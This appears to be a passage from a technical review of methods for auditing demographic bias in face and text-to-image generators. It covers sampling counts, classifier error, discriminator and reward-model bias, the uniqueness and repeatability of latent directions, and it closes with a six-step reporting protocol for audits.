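A larger guidance scale w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but usually reduces variety. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 across a range of scales. CLIP gave each picture a masculinity score from 0 to 1, and the audit looked for the scale at which the average was furthest from 0.5. The largest gap was between 0.37 and 0.47 for "lawyer", and between 0.41 and 0.51 for "librarian", which leaned feminine. For "scientist" it was between 0.07 and 0.17, so the audit did not establish whether the model met the paper's limit of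 0.10.

Those ranges come from a useful formula. For N samples at each of K settings, the margin of error at confidence level 1 − α is

√(ln(2K/α) / 2N)

With 1,000 samples at each of eight scales and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.05. But Rahman and colleagues drew the samples from a small network that predicts Stable Diffusion's scores, and the margin doesn't include that network's errors, which could easily change the conclusion about "scientist". Generating the real pictures would have taken about 11 hours per prompt at their reported speed of five seconds each, which seems reasonable for an audit.

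### Counts of generated faces

Without truncation, a generator may reproduce each group's share of the training data or exaggerate the differences. Maluleke and colleagues tested this with three sets of 12,000 photographs. Black people made up 80%, 50% and 20% of the sets, and white people made up the rest. They trained a StyleGAN2-ADA model on each set, and crowd workers labelled 1,000 faces from each model. All three models reproduced the shares in their training sets, within the margin of error. For a share of 20%, that margin is about 2.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a slight exaggeration.

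In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) found that older GANs greatly exaggerated imbalances in their training data. They trained the models on 17,245 small portraits of engineering professors at US universities, and crowd workers labelled 150 generated faces from each model. Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the photographs but 6.7% of the output of DCGAN, a simple and popular design. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% in the photographs to 1.3% with DCGAN and 11.3% with the more advanced ProGAN.

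The comparison seems to rest on only 50 labelled photographs, since that number reproduces the reported p-values for DCGAN. For ProGAN, the same number gives a p-value of 0.014 instead of the reported 0.001, so that result is weaker than reported. DCGAN's loss of non-white faces is too large to be chance. The likely cause is mode collapse, in which a GAN stops producing the rarer kinds of image in its training data.

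Huber, Luu and colleagues, in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, examined three much larger sets of generated faces for training face-recognition systems. Members of the team had helped to make two of them. The team ran the same attribute classifiers on the generated faces and on the photographs behind them. The results depend on the attribute:

- **Ethnicity** hardly changed in SFace-60, a set from a GAN trained on the web collection CASIA-WebFace. White people made up 80.5% of the photographs and 80.2% of the generated faces.
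- **Gender** became less balanced in the same set. Men made up 55% of the photographs and either 61% or 67% of the generated faces. The published figures for men and women add up to 106%, so one of them must be wrong, but the male majority grew either way.
- **Age** narrowed in the two sets from GANs trained on FFHQ. People who looked 60 or older made up 4.0% of the photographs, but only 0.6% and 0.2% of the generated faces.

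The age classifier picks the right age group only 61% of the time, but the fall is probably still real because the same classifier scored the photographs.

*Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* (Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) compared five generators, including two diffusion models. Between 85% and 98% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old, and at most 2% looked 50 or older. The three models trained on CelebA produced 61% to 71% women, while the two trained on FFHQ produced 58% men. Among faces that looked 40 or older, StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ produced more than three men for every woman.

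Without the same classifier's results for the training photographs, it is unclear how much of this skew comes from the generators. The male majority in the FFHQ models is particularly doubtful, because Huber and colleagues used a different classifier and counted slightly more women than men in FFHQ itself.

Counting also works on commercial systems that give auditors no access to latent codes. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri tested two such systems, as they stood in January 2026, on four neutral prompts and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each system. The table shows the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as men.

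| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An audit of GPT Image 1.5 that used only one of these prompts could have reported a strong male default or a strong female one, depending on the prompt. Race varied much less. The classifier labelled about 96% of Gemini's faces and 97% of GPT's as white. It found 38 Black and six Asian faces among GPT's 1,600 pictures, and no Black or Asian faces among Gemini's 1,600. If the classifier were perfect, this would put Gemini's true share of Black faces below about 0.2%.

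Gemini nevertheless gave people darker skin on average than GPT did. Its mean on the ten-step Monk scale ranged from 4.2 to 5.1 across prompts, while GPT's ranged from 3.4 to 3.9. Makeup may explain part of the difference, since most of the people Gemini generated were women. A wider range of skin colours did not come with more Black faces, so measuring skin colour cannot replace counting racial groups.

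### Errors in the count

Counts depend on whoever does the labelling. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a fraction a of a minority's faces and a fraction b of everyone else's. If the minority's true share is p, the measured share is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

With p = 2% and a = b = 98%, this gives 3.9%, nearly twice the true share, and half of the faces counted as the minority would be misclassified. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) reports considerable errors of this kind with highly accurate classifiers. It also reports that two classifiers with similar average accuracy can produce quite different errors, because the error depends on the accuracy for each group.

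In FFHQ, for example, Maluleke's crowd workers labelled 4% of faces as Black, while Huber's classifier labelled 10.7% as Black. If 4% were correct, a classifier that recognised 91% of Black faces and wrongly labelled 7% of all others as Black would label about 10% of the faces as Black. The classifier's categories probably added to the error, since it had to label everyone as Black, Asian, white or Indian, while the crowd workers could choose "Non-Black or Non-white".

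Comparisons are safer than single figures, as long as the same classifier scores both sets, because the classifier's errors could explain a difference only if they differed between the sets. Wei and colleagues use this argument to defend a gap of 13.9 percentage points between angry and neutral faces. They found no evidence that their classifier's accuracy varies enough with emotion to explain the demographic changes.

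Even a fair comparison can be unstable if many faces lie close to the classifier's cut-off. If an attribute's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and every score rises by 0.1, 4% of the faces cross a cut-off at the mean, but only 0.6% cross one set two standard deviations above it.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* found this pattern in diffusion models trained on CelebA. It compared 10,000 faces generated at each stage of training with held-out photographs. The average difference fell as low as 0.7 percentage points for attributes with few faces near the cut-off, such as "Male" and "Eyeglasses", but never below 3.3 points for attributes with many faces near it, such as "Young" and "Smiling". A change in the share of "young" faces may therefore reflect a tiny shift in apparent age across all the faces, so an auditor should report the whole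 distribution of scores as well as the share above the cut-off.

### The discriminator

Bias can also lie in a GAN's discriminator, the second network, whose scores guide the generator during training. A traversal can't show how the discriminator treats different groups.

*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) ran StyleGAN3's discriminator on the FFHQ photographs and asked people to label the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Of the 100 highest-scoring photographs, 74% showed white people and none showed Black people. Black people were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring photographs.

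The discriminator's scores rose steadily with a picture's brightness, which explains part of the pattern. But very bright pictures are rare in its training data, FFHQ, and so is pink hair, which appeared in many of the top-scoring photographs. The discriminator had therefore not simply learned to favour common features.

The team then scored 1,043 new photographs from a Google image search, cropped to the face. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered the scores of men, especially Black and white men, and of Black women, but made little difference for Asian and white women. In a regression on ratings of the faces, dark skin and long hair had the most negative effects. The search terms may have contributed, because the team included "locs" only in searches for Black men, which partly confounds hair length with hairstyle.

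Grissom and colleagues assume that a biased discriminator produces a biased generator, but they did not count the generator's outputs. In GAN theory, a perfectly trained discriminator gives low scores to the kinds of image that the generator produces more often than they occur in the training photographs. If StyleGAN3's discriminator were perfect, low scores for dark-skinned faces would therefore mean that StyleGAN3 produces too many of them. Real discriminators are far from perfect, so the scores don't establish this either. Maluleke and colleagues found that StyleGAN2-ADA produced faces in the same racial proportions as its training data, and StyleGAN3 has the same discriminator design as StyleGAN2.

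The bias might affect the quality of the faces instead of their number. When Maluleke's raters ranked generated faces by quality, the model trained on 80% white faces produced most of the best white faces, and the model trained on 20% produced none of the top ten. But among the top 500, the three models were nearly equal. The raters also preferred white faces to Black ones in 55% of comparisons between real photographs, so the ranking partly reflects their preferences or the quality of the photographs.

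The evidence linking scores to outputs is better for reward models, which play a similar part in tuning many text-to-image systems. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) examines generated pictures and reports that tuning generation to preference scores makes the faces younger, lighter-skinned, more often female and less varied in attractiveness.

### Ordinary samples along a named direction

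With access to the latent codes, an auditor can combine directions with sampling by recording where ordinary outputs fall along a named direction:

1. Draw several thousand codes with the settings that users get, including any truncation.
2. For each code w, compute its coordinate t = v · (w − μ), where v is the direction, scaled to length 1.
3. Generate the pictures and ask people to label a random subset for the attribute.
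4. Check how closely the labels follow t.
5. Report the whole distribution of t, along with the share of each label.

In the invented example, the balanced model would show two equal humps. Out of 10,000 faces from the 2% model, about 9,800 would form a hump near the mean, and about 200 would form a small bump 3.4 standard deviations away. You couldn't detect that bump from the variance alone. StyleGAN's codes probably won't show separate humps, since Härkönen and colleagues found a single peak along each component. The distribution would still be useful, because it doesn't depend on where somebody draws the line between "light" and "dark".

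The fourth step can fail even if the direction produces convincing traversals. In the toy generator from the beginning, a face looks young whenever x + y is above 0. Increasing x makes faces younger, but the sign of x correctly predicts whether a face looks young for only 75% of ordinary faces, because y matters just as much. For such a direction, the auditor should take the group's share from the labels, not from t.

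Muñoz and colleagues combined directions with sampling. They moved whole samples of StyleGAN2 faces along GANSpace components for gender and age, in steps from −2 to 2, and classified 10,000 faces at each step. The results at step 0 are the shares the generator normally produces, and the other results show how those shares change when every face is moved along the component.

Moving along a gender direction nearly always changed other attributes too. Happy faces became less common at the positive end of the InterFaceGAN and StyleSpace gender directions, but slightly more common at the positive end of the GANSpace component. The link between gender and smiling may depend on the method, or the GANSpace component may just run in the opposite direction, since its positive end can be either gender. The shares of men and women at each end would show which explanation is correct.

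### Associations that nobody listed

Counts cover only the attributes an auditor chooses to record. Balestri's software recorded gender, race, age, expression and skin tone, and Balestri noticed the women's makeup only by looking at the pictures. Directions can help auditors find other attributes to count. Traversals revealed microphones beside masculine faces in StyleGAN2, and earrings that appeared when Balakrishnan and colleagues changed images of dark-skinned men into images of women.

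Directions can also help explain why a group is missing. The StyleGAN2 model that Maluleke and colleagues tested produced no Black faces with truncation at ψ = 0.5 but did produce them without truncation, so changing that one setting brings them back. If DCGAN's non-white faces are rare because the model hardly learned to generate them, changing the codes won't help much, and engineers will have to retrain the model. A traversal that reaches convincing faces of the missing group is good evidence that the model can generate them, but failing to reach them is weaker evidence that it can't, as with GANSpace's makeup edit on men.

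An association seen in a traversal still needs to be checked by counting how often it occurs in random samples. For the microphones, an auditor could generate random faces, sort them by apparent gender and count the microphones in each group. If 10% of the men and 5% of the women had one, about 430 faces of each gender would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two groups had microphones equally often, the traversal would have shown something about extreme codes, whose outputs ordinary users rarely see.

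## Whether the directions are unique, separate and repeatable

An auditor who decides to count microphones because one appeared in a traversal is relying on the component that was traversed. Another auditor who used a different method, started with different faces or retrained the generator might never see a microphone. There is good evidence on how correlated attributes affect the directions, but much less on what happens after retraining.

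### A theorem about unlabelled data

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its coordinates corresponds to a single attribute. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee one. Suppose two or more independent attributes, z, generate the images. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every attribute. They construct f in four steps:

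1. Convert each attribute into its percentile, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. The attributes now form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. A round cloud has the same distribution after any rotation.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

Let f be a reversible function that mixes the coordinates of a generator's latent code z. A second generator could take f(z) as its input, undo f and draw the same picture as the first. Both would produce the same pictures equally often, so a method that sees only pictures can't tell them apart. If the coordinates it finds match the attributes of one generator, they mix the attributes of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data doesn't help.

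The theorem covers arbitrary data, and both works acknowledge that real generators may have some structure that favours the attributes people recognise. GANSpace also has access to the codes w, not just the pictures. If the components of a given trained generator have different variances, they are fixed apart from their signs, so two auditors with enough samples will find the same ones.

But they are unique only for the coordinates that training happened to produce. Let μ be the mean of w and C its covariance matrix, and define

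w′ = C^(−1/2) (w − μ)

A generator that takes w′, converts it back into w and continues as before will draw the same faces with the same frequencies. But the covariance matrix of w′ is the identity matrix, so every direction has equal variance and PCA cannot rank them. The components therefore depend on how the network encodes faces as well as on which faces it draws.

The directions may not be the best axes even within the space they span. *Finding the global semantic representation in GAN through Frechet Mean* keeps the subspace that an earlier method found, chooses new axes inside it and reports better separation of attributes. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, replaced PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates rather than just uncorrelated ones. They found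 that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled and that independent component analysis made them cleaner. Extracting directions with two or three methods is therefore a way to check any finding with little extra work.

### Correlated attributes

PCA always produces uncorrelated coordinates. So if apparent age and glasses are correlated among a generator's faces, one component cannot measure exactly age while another measures exactly glasses. This is why PCA mixed the two in the age-and-glasses example.

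Models trained to separate attributes have the same problem. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied variational autoencoders, whose codes are trained to follow a fixed distribution with independent coordinates. If each attribute had its own coordinate, such a model would generate the attributes independently of one another, including in combinations missing from the data. They prove that when attributes are correlated, the model can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates mix attributes.

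They also trained models on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects in a room, after correlating object size with viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate typically followed the main line of the correlation and another ran across it, much as PCA's components do. The table gives the entanglement score, which is higher when two attributes are harder to separate. A smaller spread around the line means a stronger correlation.

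| Spread around the line | Size and angle | Typical uncorrelated pair | Size and angle, after correction with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 | not reported |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 | not reported |

Träuble and colleagues corrected the mixing by fitting a linear regression that predicts the two attributes from the two mixed coordinates. Using 100 labelled pictures worked nearly as well as using 10,000. So a small amount of labelling can undo much of the mixing, although the result is no longer unsupervised.

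One closely examined model could also rebuild pictures with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. Entangled coordinates therefore don't prove that a model can't produce a particular combination.

Even complete labels don't help if a method requires independent coordinates. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated attributes cannot occupy independent parts of a code, and proposes requiring only conditional independence. The parts for age and glasses may then be correlated overall, as long as they are independent among pictures with the same attribute values.

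*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model to produce valid pictures when parts of different codes are recombined, without relying on independence. Correlating up to three pairs of attributes in Shapes3D lowered one of the model's scores from 0.84 to about 0.80, well within the variation between its three training runs. Like the other models in these experiments, it has to be trained from scratch, so it can't be used to audit somebody else's generator.

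### Repairs that can hide an association

When a component changes several attributes at once in a trained generator, the simplest way to separate them is to apply the component at only some layers. Component v4 in StyleGAN2, for example, changes lighting, age and hairstyle together. When Härkönen and colleagues applied it only from layer 5 onward, it mostly changed the lighting. This doesn't always work. In their model of dogs, turning the head often opened the mouth as well, perhaps because the two occur together in portraits of dogs.

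StyleSpace, the full set of StyleGAN2's channel settings, separates attributes better than w or the random input z. Wu and colleagues measured how far each coordinate responds to only one attribute, and how far each attribute depends on only one coordinate. On scales from 0 to 1, z scored 0.31 and 0.21, w scored 0.54 and 0.57, and StyleSpace scored 0.75 and 0.87. They tested the ordinary coordinates of w, not the principal components that GANSpace uses, so these figures don't show exactly how much StyleSpace improves on GANSpace.

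They found clean single-channel controls for 16 of the 26 attributes they searched for. They found no clean control for "big lips", and they attribute this to the attribute's correlation with skin colour in FFHQ. The channel for earrings was still entangled with gender, which is consistent with the unplanned earrings in the transects of Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues. They did not search for a skin-colour channel. They dropped the closest CelebA attribute, "pale skin", because too few generated faces clearly had it.

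Sparse autoencoders can also reduce side effects. Skierś and colleagues had a vision-language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much several aspects differed between pairs of edited pictures. Sparse features and PCA changed the intended attribute by about the same amount (4.79 and 4.76), but sparse features changed the background less (1.61 against 1.87). The ratings don't show whether a single "intended attribute" combines, say, age with gender.

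All these repairs may hide associations that an audit is meant to find. For example, Wu and colleagues found a gender channel that changes apparent gender but not hairstyle. This shows that the generator can change one without the other, but it doesn't show how often the women it generates have long hair. An auditor who keeps looking until a direction changes only one attribute, and then reports only that direction, could miss the association between gender and hair.

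An unrepaired component isn't a good measure of the association either. In the age-and-glasses example, PCA returned the same mixtures for any positive correlation, however weak. The correlation among random outputs, 0.5 in that example, measures the association directly. It makes sense to report it alongside the original component and the repaired direction.

### Starting faces

Directions can also work better on some faces than on others. In their supplement, Härkönen and colleagues show that their edits for baldness, white hair, makeup and wrinkles gave different results on different people.

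Skin colour can affect how well a traversal works too. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022), in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, developed a way to change one set of features while holding another constant, for example changing the hair but keeping the person recognisable. For a small step δ in the latent space, they maximise

‖J_c δ‖² while keeping ‖J_f δ‖² close to zero

where the Jacobian J_c records how the features to be changed respond to the step, and J_f does the same for the features to be kept. The method first finds the steps that hardly affect the fixed features, then picks those that change the others most.

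In StyleGAN2, light-skinned starting faces gave more diverse traversals than dark-skinned ones. The paper reports this in one sentence and gives no numbers, so we don't know how large the difference was. The team attributes it to the generator, which produces white faces most often. The face-recognition network that kept identity constant may also have contributed, since it could react differently to the same change in different groups. Repeating the test without that network would help separate the two explanations.

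Still, the remark matters for any audit that uses random starting faces. If 4% of them are Black, as crowd workers found for an untruncated StyleGAN2 model, an average over all faces will barely reflect how well the edit works on Black faces.

REDs are local directions, calculated separately for each face. On 50 random faces, the team compared them with random directions, directions chosen only to change the hair, and directions chosen only to preserve identity. REDs gave the best trade-off between changing the hair and preserving identity. Recalculating them after each step preserved identity even better, without reducing the change in hair.

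Global directions, which are the same for every face, did better on gender than local ones. The team explains that most generated faces look clearly male or clearly female, so a small step from any of them hardly changes apparent gender, and the local calculation picks up mostly noise. The same probably applies to eyeglasses. Local directions also take a lot of computation, since each recalculation needs 1,025 evaluations for a 512-dimensional code. An audit of apparent gender should probably start with a global direction and use local ones as a check when it fails on some faces.

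### Curvature and step size

A circle shows why long straight steps cause trouble. Suppose the realistic codes lie on a circle with a radius of 10, and an edit starts along its tangent. A step of length s ends at a distance of

√(100 + s²) − 10

from the circle. This is 0.2 for a step of 2, but 2.8 for a step of 8. Taking eight steps of length 1, and finding the new tangent before each, would end only 0.4 from the circle.

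The curved traversals of Choi and colleagues follow whichever new local direction is closest to the previous one. That direction may gradually come to control something else, so an auditor should score the intermediate pictures as well as the last one.

The choice of step size can also favour one direction or group over another. Steps of equal length or equal standard deviation may have very different effects on the picture. Wu and colleagues avoided this by requiring every edit to change the target attribute's score by the same amount.

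However, they dropped faces if 20 attempts failed to produce that change, and compared the methods only on faces where every method succeeded. This is reasonable for comparing side effects, but an audit should count the failures. If a makeup edit fails on most men, dropping those men would remove the disallowed combination of men and makeup from the results.

### Repeated runs

How much a component varies between samples depends mainly on the gap between its variance and its neighbours'. For roughly normal data, the typical angle, in radians, by which sampling error tilts component i toward component j is about

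√(λᵢλⱼ / N) / |λᵢ − λⱼ|

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the variances and N is the sample size. With 10,000 codes and variances of 2 and 1, this is less than one degree. With variances of 1.00 and 0.99, it is 57 degrees, so the two components are practically arbitrary. GANSpace's million codes would reduce this to about 6 degrees. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for GANSpace's leading components, but could be a serious one for later components computed from small samples.

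Skierś and colleagues measured repeatability in ELROND. They generated two separate sets of 5,000 pictures, calculated 25,000 gradients from each and ran PCA on each set of gradients. Across ten such pairs, the resulting subspaces overlapped by 93% on average, far more than the 3% to 5% expected for random subspaces of the size they usually found.

Two runs can find the same subspace but different axes within it, so the 93% agreement doesn't show that "component 4" means the same thing in both. The team recommends 30,000 gradients for a stable subspace but collected only 10,000 per concept for its main experiments.

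Retraining is harder to study, and direct measurements for face generators seem to be scarce. The best evidence on random variation in training comes from Locatello and colleagues, who trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, mostly on simple artificial pictures. The training method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, or 59% when combined with its main setting. The rest came from the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. They found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels.

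Those models learn their coordinates differently from StyleGAN, so the percentages may not carry over. Palaev and colleagues report that basic controlling directions appeared in GANs of every size they examined, which is encouraging for the leading components. A simple test on faces would be to train a generator twice with different seeds, extract 20 components from each and compare their response tables, though this would take a lot of compute.

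For BigGAN, Härkönen and colleagues got more useful controls from the first linear layer than from later ones. The components they compared across object classes were identical, but the same component sometimes had different effects. A direction that made pictures bluer could mean winter for one class and night for another, so finding the same direction again is not enough to confirm its name.

In diffusion models, the directions may also vary with the denoising step. Skierś and colleagues tested gradients from five steps in the noisiest part of the process, using CLIP to measure how closely each edited picture resembled its target. The similarity ranged only from 0.78 to 0.79, so the edits were about equally effective. This doesn't show that the directions were the same, and the test did not cover the later steps.

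### Selected examples

Most evidence about directions consists of rows of pictures that researchers chose. Suppose an edit works on 30% of faces. A researcher who tries it on 20 faces will get about six successes, and a figure showing three of them will make the edit look reliable.

Selecting which directions to show sometimes removes the ones an auditor would want to see. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) shows only directions that have the same effect on every class of object. It leaves out, for example, a direction that switches between day and night for one class but changes the background for another. In a face generator, the equivalent would be a direction that adds glasses to men and makeup to women.

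Some papers report their results more fully. Härkönen and colleagues show all of the first 20 components for several models, alongside 20 random directions. Wu and colleagues took the ten most localised channels for each of nine regions, such as the hair and ears, and judged that 62 of the 90 had a meaningful effect and 28 did not.

Random directions are an important comparison because they also change pictures, and people are good at naming changes. In Voynov and Babenko's face experiment, people found random directions almost as interpretable as trained ones. The steps need to be comparable, though. Härkönen and colleagues enlarged the random steps to make their effects easier to see, so their figure can't show which kind of direction has the larger effect. One fair alternative is to use the difference between two random codes w as the random direction, with a step that changes the picture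 by the same overall amount as the direction being tested.

### Race and single axes

A direction can change only the visible features that viewers associate with a racial group. It cannot measure race, even if repeated runs find the same direction, because race is a social category. People assign it partly by ancestry, history and self-description, and the categories differ between countries.

A single axis also puts faces in order, but racial groups have no natural order. If the average codes of three groups form a triangle, the direction from the first to the second doesn't determine where the third lies, and it takes two dimensions to capture the differences among all three. Similarly, Träuble and colleagues found that their correction could fail for categories without a natural order, such as colours.

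A "race" axis that runs from light to dark is in practice a skin-colour axis, and lightness alone did not separate all the groups in the Chicago Face Database. An audit is more accurate if it names the visible changes, such as skin colour or hair texture, and separately reports how raters perceived race at each end of the axis. The raters should have several categories to choose from, and the audit should say where the raters live.

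### A reporting protocol

An audit that uses unsupervised directions could deal with most of these problems by following six steps:

1. **Record the settings.** State the generator's version, the layer or denoising step, the prompt, the truncation or guidance, the number of codes and the method. Give the variance of each component, so that readers can see which ones are nearly tied.
2. **Fix the starting faces in advance.** Use the same number from every group and publish their codes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit works on 90% of one group but only 70% of another, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 62 faces per group. For a group that makes up 4% of the outputs, this means generating around 1,550 random faces.
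3. **Show every component up to a stated number.** Use the same starting faces and step sizes throughout, and include components that do nothing or spoil the picture. Show each component at all layers before showing any repaired version, and say how many repairs were tried.
4. **Include two baselines.** Score an equal number of random directions in the same way. Also score pictures that should not have changed, as Wu and colleagues did by keeping a face's code and altering only the fine random texture. Any change in those scores is noise from the classifier.
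5. **Score the effects separately for each group.** Give the average change, the spread and the number of failures for every attribute, and have people rate some of the pictures. Add the correlations between attributes in a random sample of ordinary outputs.
6. **Repeat the analysis.** Draw new codes at least once, try a second extraction method and, if possible, use a retrained generator. Within one generator, match components by the angle between them. Between generators, match them by their effects. If two components have nearly equal variances, report the plane they span instead of naming each one.

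Most of these checks take little work with GANSpace. The ratings take more, and few auditors can afford to retrain a large generator. Without retraining, an audit can still describe the generator it tested, but it shouldn't attribute the component to the training data or the generator's design, because another training run might not have produced it.
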